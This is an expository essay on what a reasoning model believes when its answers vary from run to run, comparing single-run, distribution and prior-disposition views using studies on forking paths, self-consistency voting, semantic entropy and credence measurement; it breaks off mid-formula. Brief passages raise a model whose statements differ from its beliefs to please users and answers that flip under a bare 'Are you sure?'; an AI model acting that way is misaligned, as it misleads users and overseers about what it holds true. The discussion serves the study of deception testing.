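# What a Reasoning Model Believes When Its Answer Varies from Run to Run

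## How one model gives different answers to the same question

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before giving a final answer. This working is called the chain of thought, or chain for short, and a run is one chain plus the answer at its end. Software picks the words of the chain by random draws from probabilities that the model computes. The same model may therefore answer "yes" in one run and "no" in the next, even when the question is worded exactly the same.

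It is then unclear what the model believes about the question, if it believes anything. The belief might lie in the conclusion of the current run (the single-run view), in the spread of answers over many runs (the distribution view), or in some state the model was already in before it began its chain of thought (the prior-disposition view). The question matters for testing whether a model is deceptive. Deception means knowingly misleading someone, so a test for it presupposes a belief to compare with the model's statement, as Smolin and Wilder note in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026).

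### From prompt to answer

A language model repeatedly takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "The cat sat on the", where some probability goes to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers and revises the lists through many layers, where each token's list takes in information from the tokens before it. The temporary numbers inside the network, called activations, belong to one computation on one text, whereas the weights, which training has fixed, stay the same across conversations.

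So far nothing is random, apart from small rounding effects in the hardware. The randomness comes when software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. (A setting named temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw.) A reasoning model works in the same way, except that a marker after the prompt opens a stretch of reasoning, and the final answer follows at the end of it. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) writes the probability of a whole run as a product, with r_1, r_2 and so on for the tokens of the chain and the answer:

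P(run | prompt) = p(r_1 | prompt) × p(r_2 | prompt, r_1) × p(r_3 | prompt, r_1, r_2) × …

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so an early draw can change the ending. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to name the current British head of state. If the chain of thought happens to open with "The current year is 2021", it goes on to Queen Elizabeth; if the draw gives 2024 instead, it goes on to King Charles. A model can recover from a bad start by writing that it has made a mistake and beginning again, but that correction is also sampled and may not appear in a given run.

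Their experiment measured how often this happens. They took a finished response from GPT-3.5, now an old model, and went back to each token. There they swapped in the other tokens that had at least a 5% chance of appearing, and let the model complete the text 30 times from each. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on a certain day in 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common ending was Robin Tunney, the right answer. At token 34 the response named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year, and from there nearly every continuation ended in Mia Sara. The model's confidence was about 40% at the first token and would have measured near 100% at the last.

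The answer "Mia Sara" came from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling at random, and so gives the same answer each time. Greedy decoding hides the variation but doesn't establish what the model "really" answers, because its token-by-token choices can lead to an answer that most sampled runs would not reach.

How often a chain's likely answer changes abruptly is less clear than the 2024 results suggested. In those results, the share of questions with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% in a simple coin-flip task to 63% in a task about joining the last letters of names, and the paper described the dynamics as chaotic. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with far more samples and included a small reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With 200 continuations per position, most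 of the fluctuation disappeared, and the odds of each answer hardly moved for long stretches between a few sharp forks. The study tested only two small models, on multiple-choice questions with fairly short chains, so long chains in large models may behave differently. On competition mathematics, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that 83% of the forking points its method found were in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one, often at a minor token such as a variable or a minus sign.

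The sampled reasoning affects a model's confidence as well as its final answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities was due to differences between the pieces of reasoning.

### The answer distribution, the continuation distribution and the forced answer

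When a model answers the same prompt many times, the answer distribution, o_0, is the share of runs that end in each answer. In terms of the product above, o_0("yes") is the total probability of all possible runs that end in "yes". There are too many possible runs to list, so researchers estimate this total by sampling, which works well. In *Forking Fast*, the answer counts behaved like independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the error shrank with the square root of the number of samples. The answer varies randomly between runs, but o_0 is stable for a given model and prompt.

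Now take one particular chain, keep its first t tokens, and let the model finish from there many times over. The share of these continuations that end in each answer is the continuation distribution, o_t. The notation comes from the 2024 paper, which weighted outcomes by the model's token probabilities where the definition just given counts runs; both aim at the chance that the text so far will end in a given answer. As t grows, o_t traces a curve for that chain. The curve obeys a simple rule, which follows from the definition. Before the next token falls, the chance of "yes" equals the average of the chances after it, weighted by how likely each token is:

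o_t("yes") = the sum, over possible next tokens w, of p(w) × o_t+1("yes", given w)

A fork that raises the odds of "yes" on some runs must therefore lower them on others. A single chain can move all the way to one answer, but the average over all chains stays at o_0 throughout.

At t = 0 nothing is fixed yet, and the curve starts at the answer distribution. By the end of the chain, the reasoning has normally reached a result, the last tokens only report it, and o_t is at or very near 100% for one answer, which is the conclusion of that run. The distribution view and the single-run view therefore pick out the two ends of one curve, but this does not settle which end should be called the model's belief. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is not enough to interpret a reasoning model and that researchers have to study the distribution of chains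 a prompt can produce. But their argument is about what causes a model's decisions, and a defender of the single-run view could accept all of it.

The prior-disposition view depends instead on the model's state before any reasoning. One way to measure that state is to have the model answer without reasoning. The forced answer, f_t, is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers when made to answer immediately after t tokens of the chain; f_0 is the forced answer with no chain. The 2024 experiment used a similar method on its finished responses, appending "Therefore, the answer is" and recording the probabilities of the next token.

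o_0 and f_0 are easy to confuse because both describe the model just before its chain of reasoning begins. o_0 is the distribution of answers the model would reach by reasoning from that point, while f_0 is the distribution of answers it would give without reasoning. If the model is asked for the product of two five-digit numbers, f_0 may put very little probability on the right number even if nearly every run reaches it by reasoning.

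Another way to study this variation is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations rather than its written output. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello; probes on its activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used reasoning models' activations to predict and control how uncertain a model was at different points in its chain of thought. If a probe can predict how the runs will come out, the activations may contain a settled opinion about the question, or only early signs of which way the reasoning tends to go.

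### An invented example

Here is a made-up case that keeps the three views apart. A user puts a yes/no question to a reasoning model. Of 100 runs, 70 end in "yes" and 30 in "no". Every run, whichever way it ends, states that it is 90% sure of its own answer. Made to answer with no reasoning, the model gives "yes" a probability of 55%. (Treat the 70% as exact. With real data, 100 runs would leave a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100.)

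A single early choice between two approaches could produce these figures. Suppose 60% of chains start with an approach that leads to "yes" 90% of the time, and the other 40% start with one that leads to "yes" 40% of the time. Then 70% of all chains end in "yes" (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70). In a chain that takes the second approach and ends in "no", the probability of "yes" starts at 70%, falls to 40% when the chain takes that approach, and reaches 0% by the time it answers.

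Credence, a degree of belief between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true), is useful for comparing the views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives a standard explanation of credence in terms of betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing otherwise.

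In one of the 30 runs that ended in "no", the model believes on the single-run view that the answer is no, and its credence in "yes" is 0.10 if one trusts its stated confidence. On the distribution view, its credence in "yes" is 0.70, and the "no" the user sees is a minority result. On the prior-disposition view, its credence in "yes" is 0.55, which is close to having no opinion, so far as f_0 is a good measure of the earlier state.

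Even once we settle on a credence for the model, we may not know what it believes outright. Some philosophers think that someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery can be 99.99% confident of losing without believing that they will lose, since the outcome is open until the draw. So a defender of the distribution view who arrives at a credence of 0.70 needs a further argument to conclude that the model believes the answer is yes.

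### What would make any of these a belief

Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs, which a person is currently thinking about, from dispositional beliefs, which the person holds without thinking about them. In the encyclopedia's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. His belief is occurrent when the thought crosses his mind and dispositional the rest of the time, when it is still ready to guide what he says and buys. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's dispositional representations would be stored in its weights and its occurrent ones would consist in activations. A conclusion at the end of a chain of reasoning looks most like an occurrent belief. The prior-disposition view concerns dispositional belief, which is more than a readiness to form an opinion once the question comes up.

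There is wide agreement that beliefs respond to evidence, guide action and, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds, serve as fixed points when a person reasons about something else. People disagree about what it takes to have a belief.

Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if assuming it has that belief, along with suitable desires and a fair degree of rationality, predicts its behaviour well. They don't require any particular internal process. With a reasoning model, the obvious difficulty is deciding whether to predict the rest of the current run or the results of the next hundred.

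Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will say so when asked, will not stop at the shop for more, and will be surprised to find none. Many dispositionalists also count private reactions, such as feeling the surprise without showing it. The theory fits a stable pattern more easily than a passing thought, and a strict version treats an occurrent judgement as a manifestation of a belief rather than a belief itself.

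Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that has that content and plays the right part in reasoning and action, so a mere trace of the information is not enough. On this view, probes matter a good deal, as do experiments that alter a model's activations to see whether the output changes.

Some deny that language models have beliefs on any of these accounts, while others deny only that they have beliefs of a particular sort. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that they have no beliefs about what words mean, and that any implicit beliefs they gained from training are about statistical correlations between tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies that debunking arguments in general tend to assume what they set out to prove. Experiments are unlikely to settle this dispute. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number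 inferred for each case, interpreted as a degree of belief, predicts much of how capable models answer differently worded prompts. They grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still refuse to use the word "belief". The question about runs is therefore conditional: if a reasoning model has a belief about the answer, where is that belief located?

Variation between runs is one reason to doubt that a model has beliefs. Wilder remarks in a blog post on the psychology of language models that an agent cannot really be said to hold beliefs if its response in one situation reveals nothing about its response in another. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs and desires. They are discussing models that behave differently when the wording of a prompt changes. The threat is if anything worse when answers vary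 between runs of one prompt, because not even the wording has changed. One reply they consider is that each session with a model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Applied to runs, this comes close to the single-run view. Another is that the model may have something stable, such as a goal of pleasing the user, despite its varying output. In that case, what it writes on a given occasion can differ from what it believes.

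## Belief as the conclusion of one run

Someone who multiplies 37 by 48 on paper usually has no opinion about the product until she works it out. She then believes it is 1,776, even if she might have reached a different result on another attempt. On the single-run view, a reasoning model likewise has no settled opinion until it has worked through the question, and then it believes whatever it has concluded. So in the invented example, the model believes the answer is yes in 70 of the 100 runs and no in the other 30.

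### Making up one's mind

The view can draw on philosophers who write about how people know their own beliefs. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran takes up Gareth Evans's observation that people answer the question "Do you think there will be a third world war?" by thinking about world affairs, not about themselves. Moran explains this by arguing that a person normally settles what she believes by settling what is true. He contrasts this with a patient who learns from her analyst that she has a belief. If she accepts the analyst's evidence but can't reach the belief by considering the facts, she knows about it only as she might know about someone else's belief.

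A defender of the single-run view can compare the answer distribution to what the analyst tells the patient. Suppose a run has ended in "no" and the user reports that 70 of 100 runs ended in "yes". The report shows how the model tends to answer, and it may be a good reason to reconsider. But in this run the model weighed considerations about the question itself and concluded "no". If Moran is right about people, that kind of process determines what one believes.

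In *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005), Nishi Shah and David Velleman distinguish judgment, the act of affirming that something is true, from belief, the state of taking it to be true. A judgment normally produces a belief. They advise people who want to know what they already believe to ask themselves the question and note their first response without reasoning, because reasoning may change the state they are trying to observe. This would explain how a model can give 55% for "yes" when forced to answer before reasoning, then end a run 90% sure of "no". On the single-run view, these figures don't conflict, because the reasoning either changed the model's belief or formed one where it had none.

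Much of what a chain contains is no candidate for belief. A model may assume that a number is even in order to derive a contradiction, without believing that the number is even. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the general point that beliefs are only one kind of representation, and that their standards of correctness distinguish them from the rest. A false supposition can be a perfectly good supposition, while a false belief is a mistake. The final answer is the part of the run that the model puts forward as true. (Chains that continue after the answer is settled raise a doubt about whether the model is deliberating at all.)

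### The chain as working memory

A model's weights stay fixed during a run, so it has to keep intermediate results in the text and the activations that go with it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the mechanism. For each token, the model's attention layers compute a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information itself. The software keeps both in a cache. When the model processes a later token, it computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and mixes in the values of the earlier tokens that match best. In Llama 3 70B, an open model with 80 layers that each compute 8 key-value pairs per token, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

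The cache can contain information that the words do not yet show. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin cite, researchers asked the model Claude to write a line that rhymed with one about a man grabbing a carrot. Activations representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before Claude had written any of the line that ended in that word.

They also ran a small experiment. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and asked it ten times who it was. Each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then edited the cached keys and values at the positions of the model's own earlier words, shifting them towards its usual assistant character without changing the text. After this edit, it called itself a language model all ten times. They call the result preliminary, and it covers only one model and one conversation, but it is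 direct evidence that a model's later statements depend on activations stored earlier in the conversation as well as on the words.

Runs don't share a cache, so if run 12 concludes "no", that conclusion can affect every later token of run 12 but no token of run 13. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas describes a language model as beginning a text with no commitment to a particular set of beliefs. Each token it samples adds information about the supposed author, which limits what that author can plausibly say later. Andreas was writing about models that imitate human documents, but a chain of thought works in much the same way. Once the model has written "so the answer is no", its explanation, advice and replies to the user tend to follow from that conclusion.

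Some chat systems delete the chain of thought from the context before the user's next message, so the model continues from its answer alone. This need not end the belief, since people often remember a result after they have forgotten how they worked it out.

### Who the believer would be

The model is the same in all 100 runs, which is a reason to hesitate before calling it the believer, even though it is the obvious candidate. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, gives a separate reason, that a bare language model only computes probabilities and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. He is happy to speak of the knowledge encoded in the bare model but finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive.

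Philosophers have proposed several alternatives, and they give different verdicts on the example.

| Candidate believer | What it is | What it believes when 70 runs end in "yes" and 30 in "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The architecture and weights, wherever they run | Nothing definite, unless some rule turns the mixture into one belief |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | Whatever the conversations on that hardware conclude, often several things at once |
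| Virtual instance | The model as it runs on one conversation | The conclusion of that run |
| Thread | One conversation, even if the model changes midway | The conclusion of that run |
| Instance-persona | The part of one conversation in which the model keeps one character | The conclusion of that run, while the character lasts |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one character, in every conversation | "Yes" in 70 branches and "no" in 30 |

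David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues for threads. He avoids the dispute about real belief by defining quasi-belief. A system quasi-believes something if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. This standard is easy to meet. In Chalmers's example, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment occupies a certain space.

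The harder question for Chalmers is what has the quasi-beliefs. On Beckmann and Butlin's account, he rejects the model as the answer because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves wildly differently in different contexts. He rejects hardware because different servers may handle a user's first and second messages, and each also serves many other people. A thread avoids these problems. It is a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation history of the one before, so roughly speaking, memory holds it together.

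Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question as interpretationists in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They agree with Chalmers that no one set of beliefs and desires adequately predicts everything a model does across conversations. An instance is easier to predict, because it tends to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue goals that its prompt supplies. Beckmann and Butlin add that, on this approach, one should avoid dividing the system too finely. If 99 of 100 runs agree, treating the model as one believer predicts nearly as well as treating each run separately, and it is simpler. The single-run view is therefore useful only on questions where the runs' answers differ.

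Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread. Some services switch models during a conversation. The new model cannot use the old one's cached keys and values, so it has to read the transcript from the beginning and compute its own. If the switch came halfway through the line about the rabbit, the new model might well finish with a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation probably contains two minds in succession. When a run uses only one model, the thread and the virtual instance coincide, and either can be treated as the believer.

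They also take seriously the idea that a believer is a persona, a stable character with its own values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. This changes little for ordinary factual questions. The "yes" runs and the "no" runs normally have the same persona, so it can't explain why their answers differ.

The model-persona view, however, would combine all 100 runs into one believer with contradictory beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a related case in which two users tell the same persona inconsistent things about recent events. They reply that such a mind would have many branches, whose beliefs can differ because their experiences do, as a person's can at different times. This reply is weaker for repeated runs of one prompt, because every branch has the same evidence and only the random draws differ. Treating each instance as a separate believer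 avoids the contradiction.

### Measuring the belief of a model and of an instance

Smolin and Wilder made the choice between model and instance measurable. They first needed a way to infer a belief from behaviour. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to screen patients for chronic kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher.

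For each case they gave the model 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating or a probability range, and 13 asked for a yes/no decision. Twelve of the decisions set the same four thresholds in three different ways. For a threshold of 10%, for example, they told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%, offered it a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, or described a missed case as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary screening. Anyone who maximises expected value should switch from no to yes at 10% in all three.

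They then assigned each case one hidden degree of belief, z. For a yes/no decision on prompt j, their equation is:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j greater than 0

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constants α_j and β_j depend on the prompt, and z depends on the case. Because β_j is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. This constraint matters because, as Wilder points out, one can rationalise any behaviour by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and preferences.

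When a prompt gives a threshold τ, a variant of the equation replaces logit(z) with logit(z) − logit(τ). Suppose α is 0, β is 2 and the threshold is 10%. If z is 10%, the model's answer is "yes" half the time. If z is 20%, it is "yes" about 84% of the time. A perfectly consistent decision-maker would have a very large β and switch abruptly from "no" to "yes" at the threshold.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a z inferred from some of a model's responses could predict the others, and scored the predictions by concordance. Concordance is how often, given one patient the model chose to screen and one it did not, the prediction gave the first patient the higher chance of screening. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in responses. The predictions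 were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number hardly improved them. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the responses together.

This result suggests that a capable model has a definite credence and acts on it. Taken alone, though, it is better evidence for something the instances share than for the single-run view. The 16 prompts went to separate instances, and nearly all the prompts told the model to reason before answering, so one value of z fits the conclusions of up to 16 different stretches of reasoning about the same case.

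Smolin and Wilder separated the variation between pieces of reasoning about the same case from the variation between answers that follow the same reasoning. They tested Gemma 3 12B and the more capable DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each domain. For each case, the model produced five pieces of reasoning, called prefixes, and then five answers after each prefix, which gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 probabilities per model and domain. They measured the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance within a case that is due to differences between prefixes.

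In an invented example, a model reasons about a patient twice and gives two probabilities after each piece of reasoning, or prefix. It gives 0.80 and 0.60 after the first prefix, and 0.60 and 0.40 after the second. The four answers average 0.60 and differ from that by 0.20, 0, 0 and −0.20, so the total variance, which is the average of the squared differences, is 0.02. The averages for the two prefixes are 0.70 and 0.50, each 0.10 away from 0.60, so the variance between prefixes is 0.01. The intraclass correlation is 0.01 / 0.02, or 0.5. (This treats the four answers as the whole population; a real sample would need a correction for its small size.) The correlation would be 1 if the model always answered 0.70 after the first prefix and 0.50 after the second, and 0 if both prefixes led to the same average.

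Smolin and Wilder's typical value of about 0.5 is a proportion, so it does not measure how far apart the answers were. Answers of 0.62 and 0.60 after one prefix and 0.60 and 0.58 after the other would also give 0.5, and few people would say those two instances disagreed.

In a further experiment on behaviour, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 prefixes per case and gave all 16 prompts after each one. They used the three probability reports to predict the 13 decisions, and vice versa. Predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when the evidence came from the same prefix as the responses being predicted. Evidence from a different prefix for the same case still typically predicted better than chance.

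The advantage of the same prefix supports the single-run view. If only the model had beliefs, it should not matter which piece of reasoning an instance had written. The reasoning affected decisions and bets as well as the number the model stated, as one would expect if the instance had formed a belief. A complete run would probably show a larger effect. The prefixes deliberately included no request for a numerical verdict, and the prompts that followed invited more reasoning, so the experiment tested instances that had only partly made up their minds. After a final answer the correlation should be close to 1, although partly simply because the model can copy what it has just written.

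The success of the different prefix is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Two prefixes for the same case are sampled independently, so neither contains information about the particular turns the other takes. Any remaining predictive power must come from what they share, which is the weights and the case. It may come mostly from the case, since any competent reader would rate an elderly patient with high blood pressure as more likely to be a kidney patient than a healthy young one, and concordance measures how often such pairs are ranked correctly. Measuring how much the weights contribute would require comparing prefixes from two different models, but this experiment compared prefixes within each model.

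I would not put too much weight on the exact figure of one half.

Gemma 3 12B is not a reasoning model, and the prefixes were ordinary replies to a request for reasoning, so the proportion could be quite different for the long chains of thought that reasoning models are trained to produce. Smolin and Wilder conclude only that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from those of the base model.

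### Too many believers, and too short-lived

On the single-run view, 100 runs of one prompt produce 100 believers, and a popular service would produce millions every day. It is also unclear why the division should stop at runs. Congdon notes that software could in principle alternate between two models from one token to the next, and he expects the text would still be coherent. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of the individual token. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has a related worry that the transcript and the similarity of the weights don't connect many separate computations closely enough to make them one lasting subject.

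Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that the cached activations supply a much richer connection. This also gives the single-run view a principled reason to stop at one run, because cached activations link the tokens within a run but do not link separate runs. In Congdon's alternating text, each model would read the other's words without inheriting its activations, so coherent text would not be enough to make a single believer.

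On the single-run view, 100 runs of a model count as 100 believers. That number is not much of an objection, since 100 jurors who read the same file and split 70 to 30 are also 100 believers. A more serious difficulty is that jurors bring different histories to the file, while the runs begin as exact duplicates. The single-run view can describe what each run concludes, but explaining why 70 of them agree requires going back to the weights and the prompt they share. Someone who treats answer frequencies as credences starts from that common source.

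The other objection is that the belief disappears when the conversation ends. Beckmann and Butlin concede that it is strange for minds to begin and end with bursts of activity while the machinery that produces them persists. But a belief doesn't have to last long. A shopper believes that her car is on level three, relies on this for an hour, and never thinks of it again.

In many cases the belief may still exist after the run ends. If the service keeps the transcript, the same model can process it again and rebuild almost exactly the same activations. One could compare the stored conversation to a sleeping person, who still has beliefs because she will act on them when she wakes. The comparison fails if the service has deleted the transcript, or if it has retired the model and a different one processes the text. A defender of the single-run view should accept that the belief is then gone,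 though on the thread view it might survive a change of model.

### A conclusion that one question would overturn

Some conclusions last only until the next message. Congdon objects that telling a model to act as a villain immediately inverts its quasi-beliefs, and that a state a single prompt can invert looks more like a prediction about the context than a psychological state.

Whether a prompt that changes a model's answer also changes its belief depends on what the prompt does. If the user asks "Did you notice that the patient is already on dialysis?" and the model changes its answer, it has responded to evidence, as a believer should. People also abandon beliefs after one good question. An instruction to play a villain is different because the model may only be pretending. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations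 of what is true stayed largely intact. They also cite a study in which the direction in the activations that separates true claims from false ones shifted with the persona. So a change of role doesn't always change the belief, but sometimes it may.

If a bare "Are you sure?" reverses the model's answer, that counts against treating the conclusion as a belief. The question adds no evidence and doesn't ask the model to pretend, so the conclusion was guiding very little. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses simulated characters that run on a language model, one of which starts with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Without that goal, it would be hard to explain what connects the character's many conversations that day or how the party comes about. Attributing a belief should also help explain behaviour, but a conclusion that lasts for one sentence leaves hardly any behaviour to explain.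 On Shah and Velleman's distinction between judgment and belief, such a run may contain a judgment that never became a belief.

One could test this on the invented example by taking a run that ended in "no", adding the message "Please check that again", and sampling 100 continuations. If about 70 of them end in "yes", the run's conclusion has had no detectable effect, and the model has returned to its original answer distribution. If 95 stay with "no", the conclusion has some influence on the instance, though the model might just be repeating a word from the context. To help rule that out, one could instead request a decision that depends on the answer, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet, without mentioning the answer itself. Smolin and Wilder's 13 decisions come close to this, but none of them challenged the earlier reasoning.

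## Belief as the distribution over many runs

On the distribution view, the model's belief consists of what the weights and the prompt contribute to the 100 runs in the invented example, excluding the effects of random sampling. The simplest form of the view gives the model a credence of 0.70 in "yes" during every run.

### Adding up the chains

Any one chain is a draw from a distribution that the model defines. To find the probability of an answer, one takes each possible chain, multiplies its probability by the probability of the answer given that chain, and adds up the results:

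P(answer | prompt) = the sum, over all chains, of P(chain | prompt) × P(answer | chain, prompt)

Statisticians call this marginalising over the chains, and the result is the answer distribution, o_0. Richardson, Feng and colleagues, in *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, call it the latent-trace model and credit it to Dohan and colleagues in 2022. The earlier calculation with two approaches applied the same formula to chains that all fell into two groups.

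Each term in the sum is tiny. Keeling and Street (2024) calculate in a footnote to *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that a sequence of 50 words, each with a probability of 0.8, has an overall probability of about 0.000014. A chain of several thousand tokens is so improbable that the model will almost certainly never write it again. It would be odd to locate the model's opinion in one chance chain when the distribution over many runs is stable.

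Comparing chains by their raw probability would also favour short ones. Richardson and colleagues describe a model that was asked whether a sea kayak would fit into a normal car. Its case for "no" had three steps, with scores of 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, and its case for "yes" had two, with scores of 0.921 and 0.92. The steps for "no" have the higher average, but the product is 0.79 for "no" and 0.85 for "yes", because "no" has one more score to multiply. Sampling complete runs and counting their answers avoids this problem, since each kind of chain appears in proportion to its total probability.

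The distribution view can also explain why single runs of reasoning models tend to sound so sure. Much of a model's uncertainty may be over which reasoning chain it produces, leaving less by the time it answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared stated confidence with a measure based on the probabilities of the answer tokens. In ordinary models, the token measure was consistently better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In reasoning models, it did worse than stated confidence in four of seven comparisons, probably because the uncertainty was spread along the chain rather than concentrated at the answer.

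*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a more extreme effect in models that handle images as well as text. The experimenters had a model reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation, on 200 questions about mathematics in pictures. After one round, the probability of the answer tokens rose to nearly 100%, but the model's accuracy did not improve. If a model becomes more certain merely because it has already written something down, its certainty at the end of a run is weak evidence of what its weights support.

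The view suits dispositionalists. Keeling and Street suggest that a person with a given credence may be disposed to report figures near it, even though any single report is unreliable. The view also avoids the contradiction of one model believing every conclusion its runs reach, because it treats a 70/30 split as one moderate opinion. The distribution also predicts later runs well. Someone betting on run 101 would want to know the 70/30 split and would learn little from reading run 100.

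### From voting to semantic entropy

Researchers first summed over chains to get better answers, not to find out what models believe. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) replaced greedy decoding with a procedure that samples varied chains and returns the most common answer, regardless of how each chain reached it. The procedure improved results by a wide margin on all four language models in the study.

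Voting favors the model's most common answer, so it raises accuracy when that answer is right and lowers it when that answer is wrong. If a single run is right 70% of the time on some question, a vote of three runs is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and a vote of 11 runs about 92%. If a single run is right only 30% of the time and the wrong runs all give the same answer, a vote of 11 is right about 8% of the time. Since voting raised accuracy overall, the most common answer tends to be the right one, which is some evidence that frequencies carry information about the truth.

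Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers or letters. With free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and uncertainty about wording can look like uncertainty about the facts. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) dealt with this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same, and computing the entropy of the groups:

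semantic entropy = − the sum, over meanings c, of p(c) × ln p(c)

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues calculated the probability of a meaning from the token probabilities of the answers in its group. A simpler version, which *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) calls discrete semantic entropy, uses how often each meaning occurs instead. For the 70/30 split, it is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.61. It would be 0 if all runs agreed and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings.

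*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) still uses semantic entropy as a reference method, alongside kernel language entropy, a generalisation that allows answers to be related without being equivalent. Entropy is an incomplete account of belief because it measures how divided the answers are but not which answer is most common. A model that answers "yes" in 70% of runs has the same entropy as one that answers "no" in 70% of runs.

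Some current products combine several lines of reasoning before they reply. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a mode that generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it reaches an answer. According to Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, the Gemini 3 version explores multiple hypotheses simultaneously, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* dates the next version to February 2026. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra in a pro mode which, according to OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra Pro*, a reseller's page, has the same underlying model but spends far more reasoning tokens on each request. (The extra tokens could go into parallel chains or into one longer chain, so pro mode need not involve any voting.)

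These products complicate the distribution view because they change what counts as a run. Suppose a company samples 11 chains from the model in the invented example and shows users the majority answer. Users now see "yes" 92% of the time, although the weights have not changed. A defender of the distribution view can say that 0.70 is the model's credence and that 92% describes the larger system. But the defender then needs a reason to treat the distribution over single chains as the basic one, and it can't be that this distribution describes what users see.

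### Keeling and Street on counting answers

Keeling and Street examine the practice of inferring a model's credences from its repeated answers, which they call consistency-based estimation. Their example is the question of who directed *Fight Club*. If a model says David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, researchers infer that its confidence in Fincher is about 95%. If it says Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer that its confidence in Fincher is about 40%.

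Counting answers is meant to correct a weakness in asking the model how confident it is. The reply is itself a random draw, so even a model with a definite credence might report a different number on a given run. One can ask 100 times and look at the distribution of reports. If 95% is the most common reply and nearly all the others lie between 93% and 97%, the model is plausibly about 95% sure.

They object that the person running the model can change these counts without changing the model. For each possible next token, the network computes a score called a logit, and the software converts the logits x_1, x_2 and so on into probabilities with the softmax formula, where T is the temperature:

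p_k = e^(x_k / T) / (the sum, over all tokens i, of e^(x_i / T))

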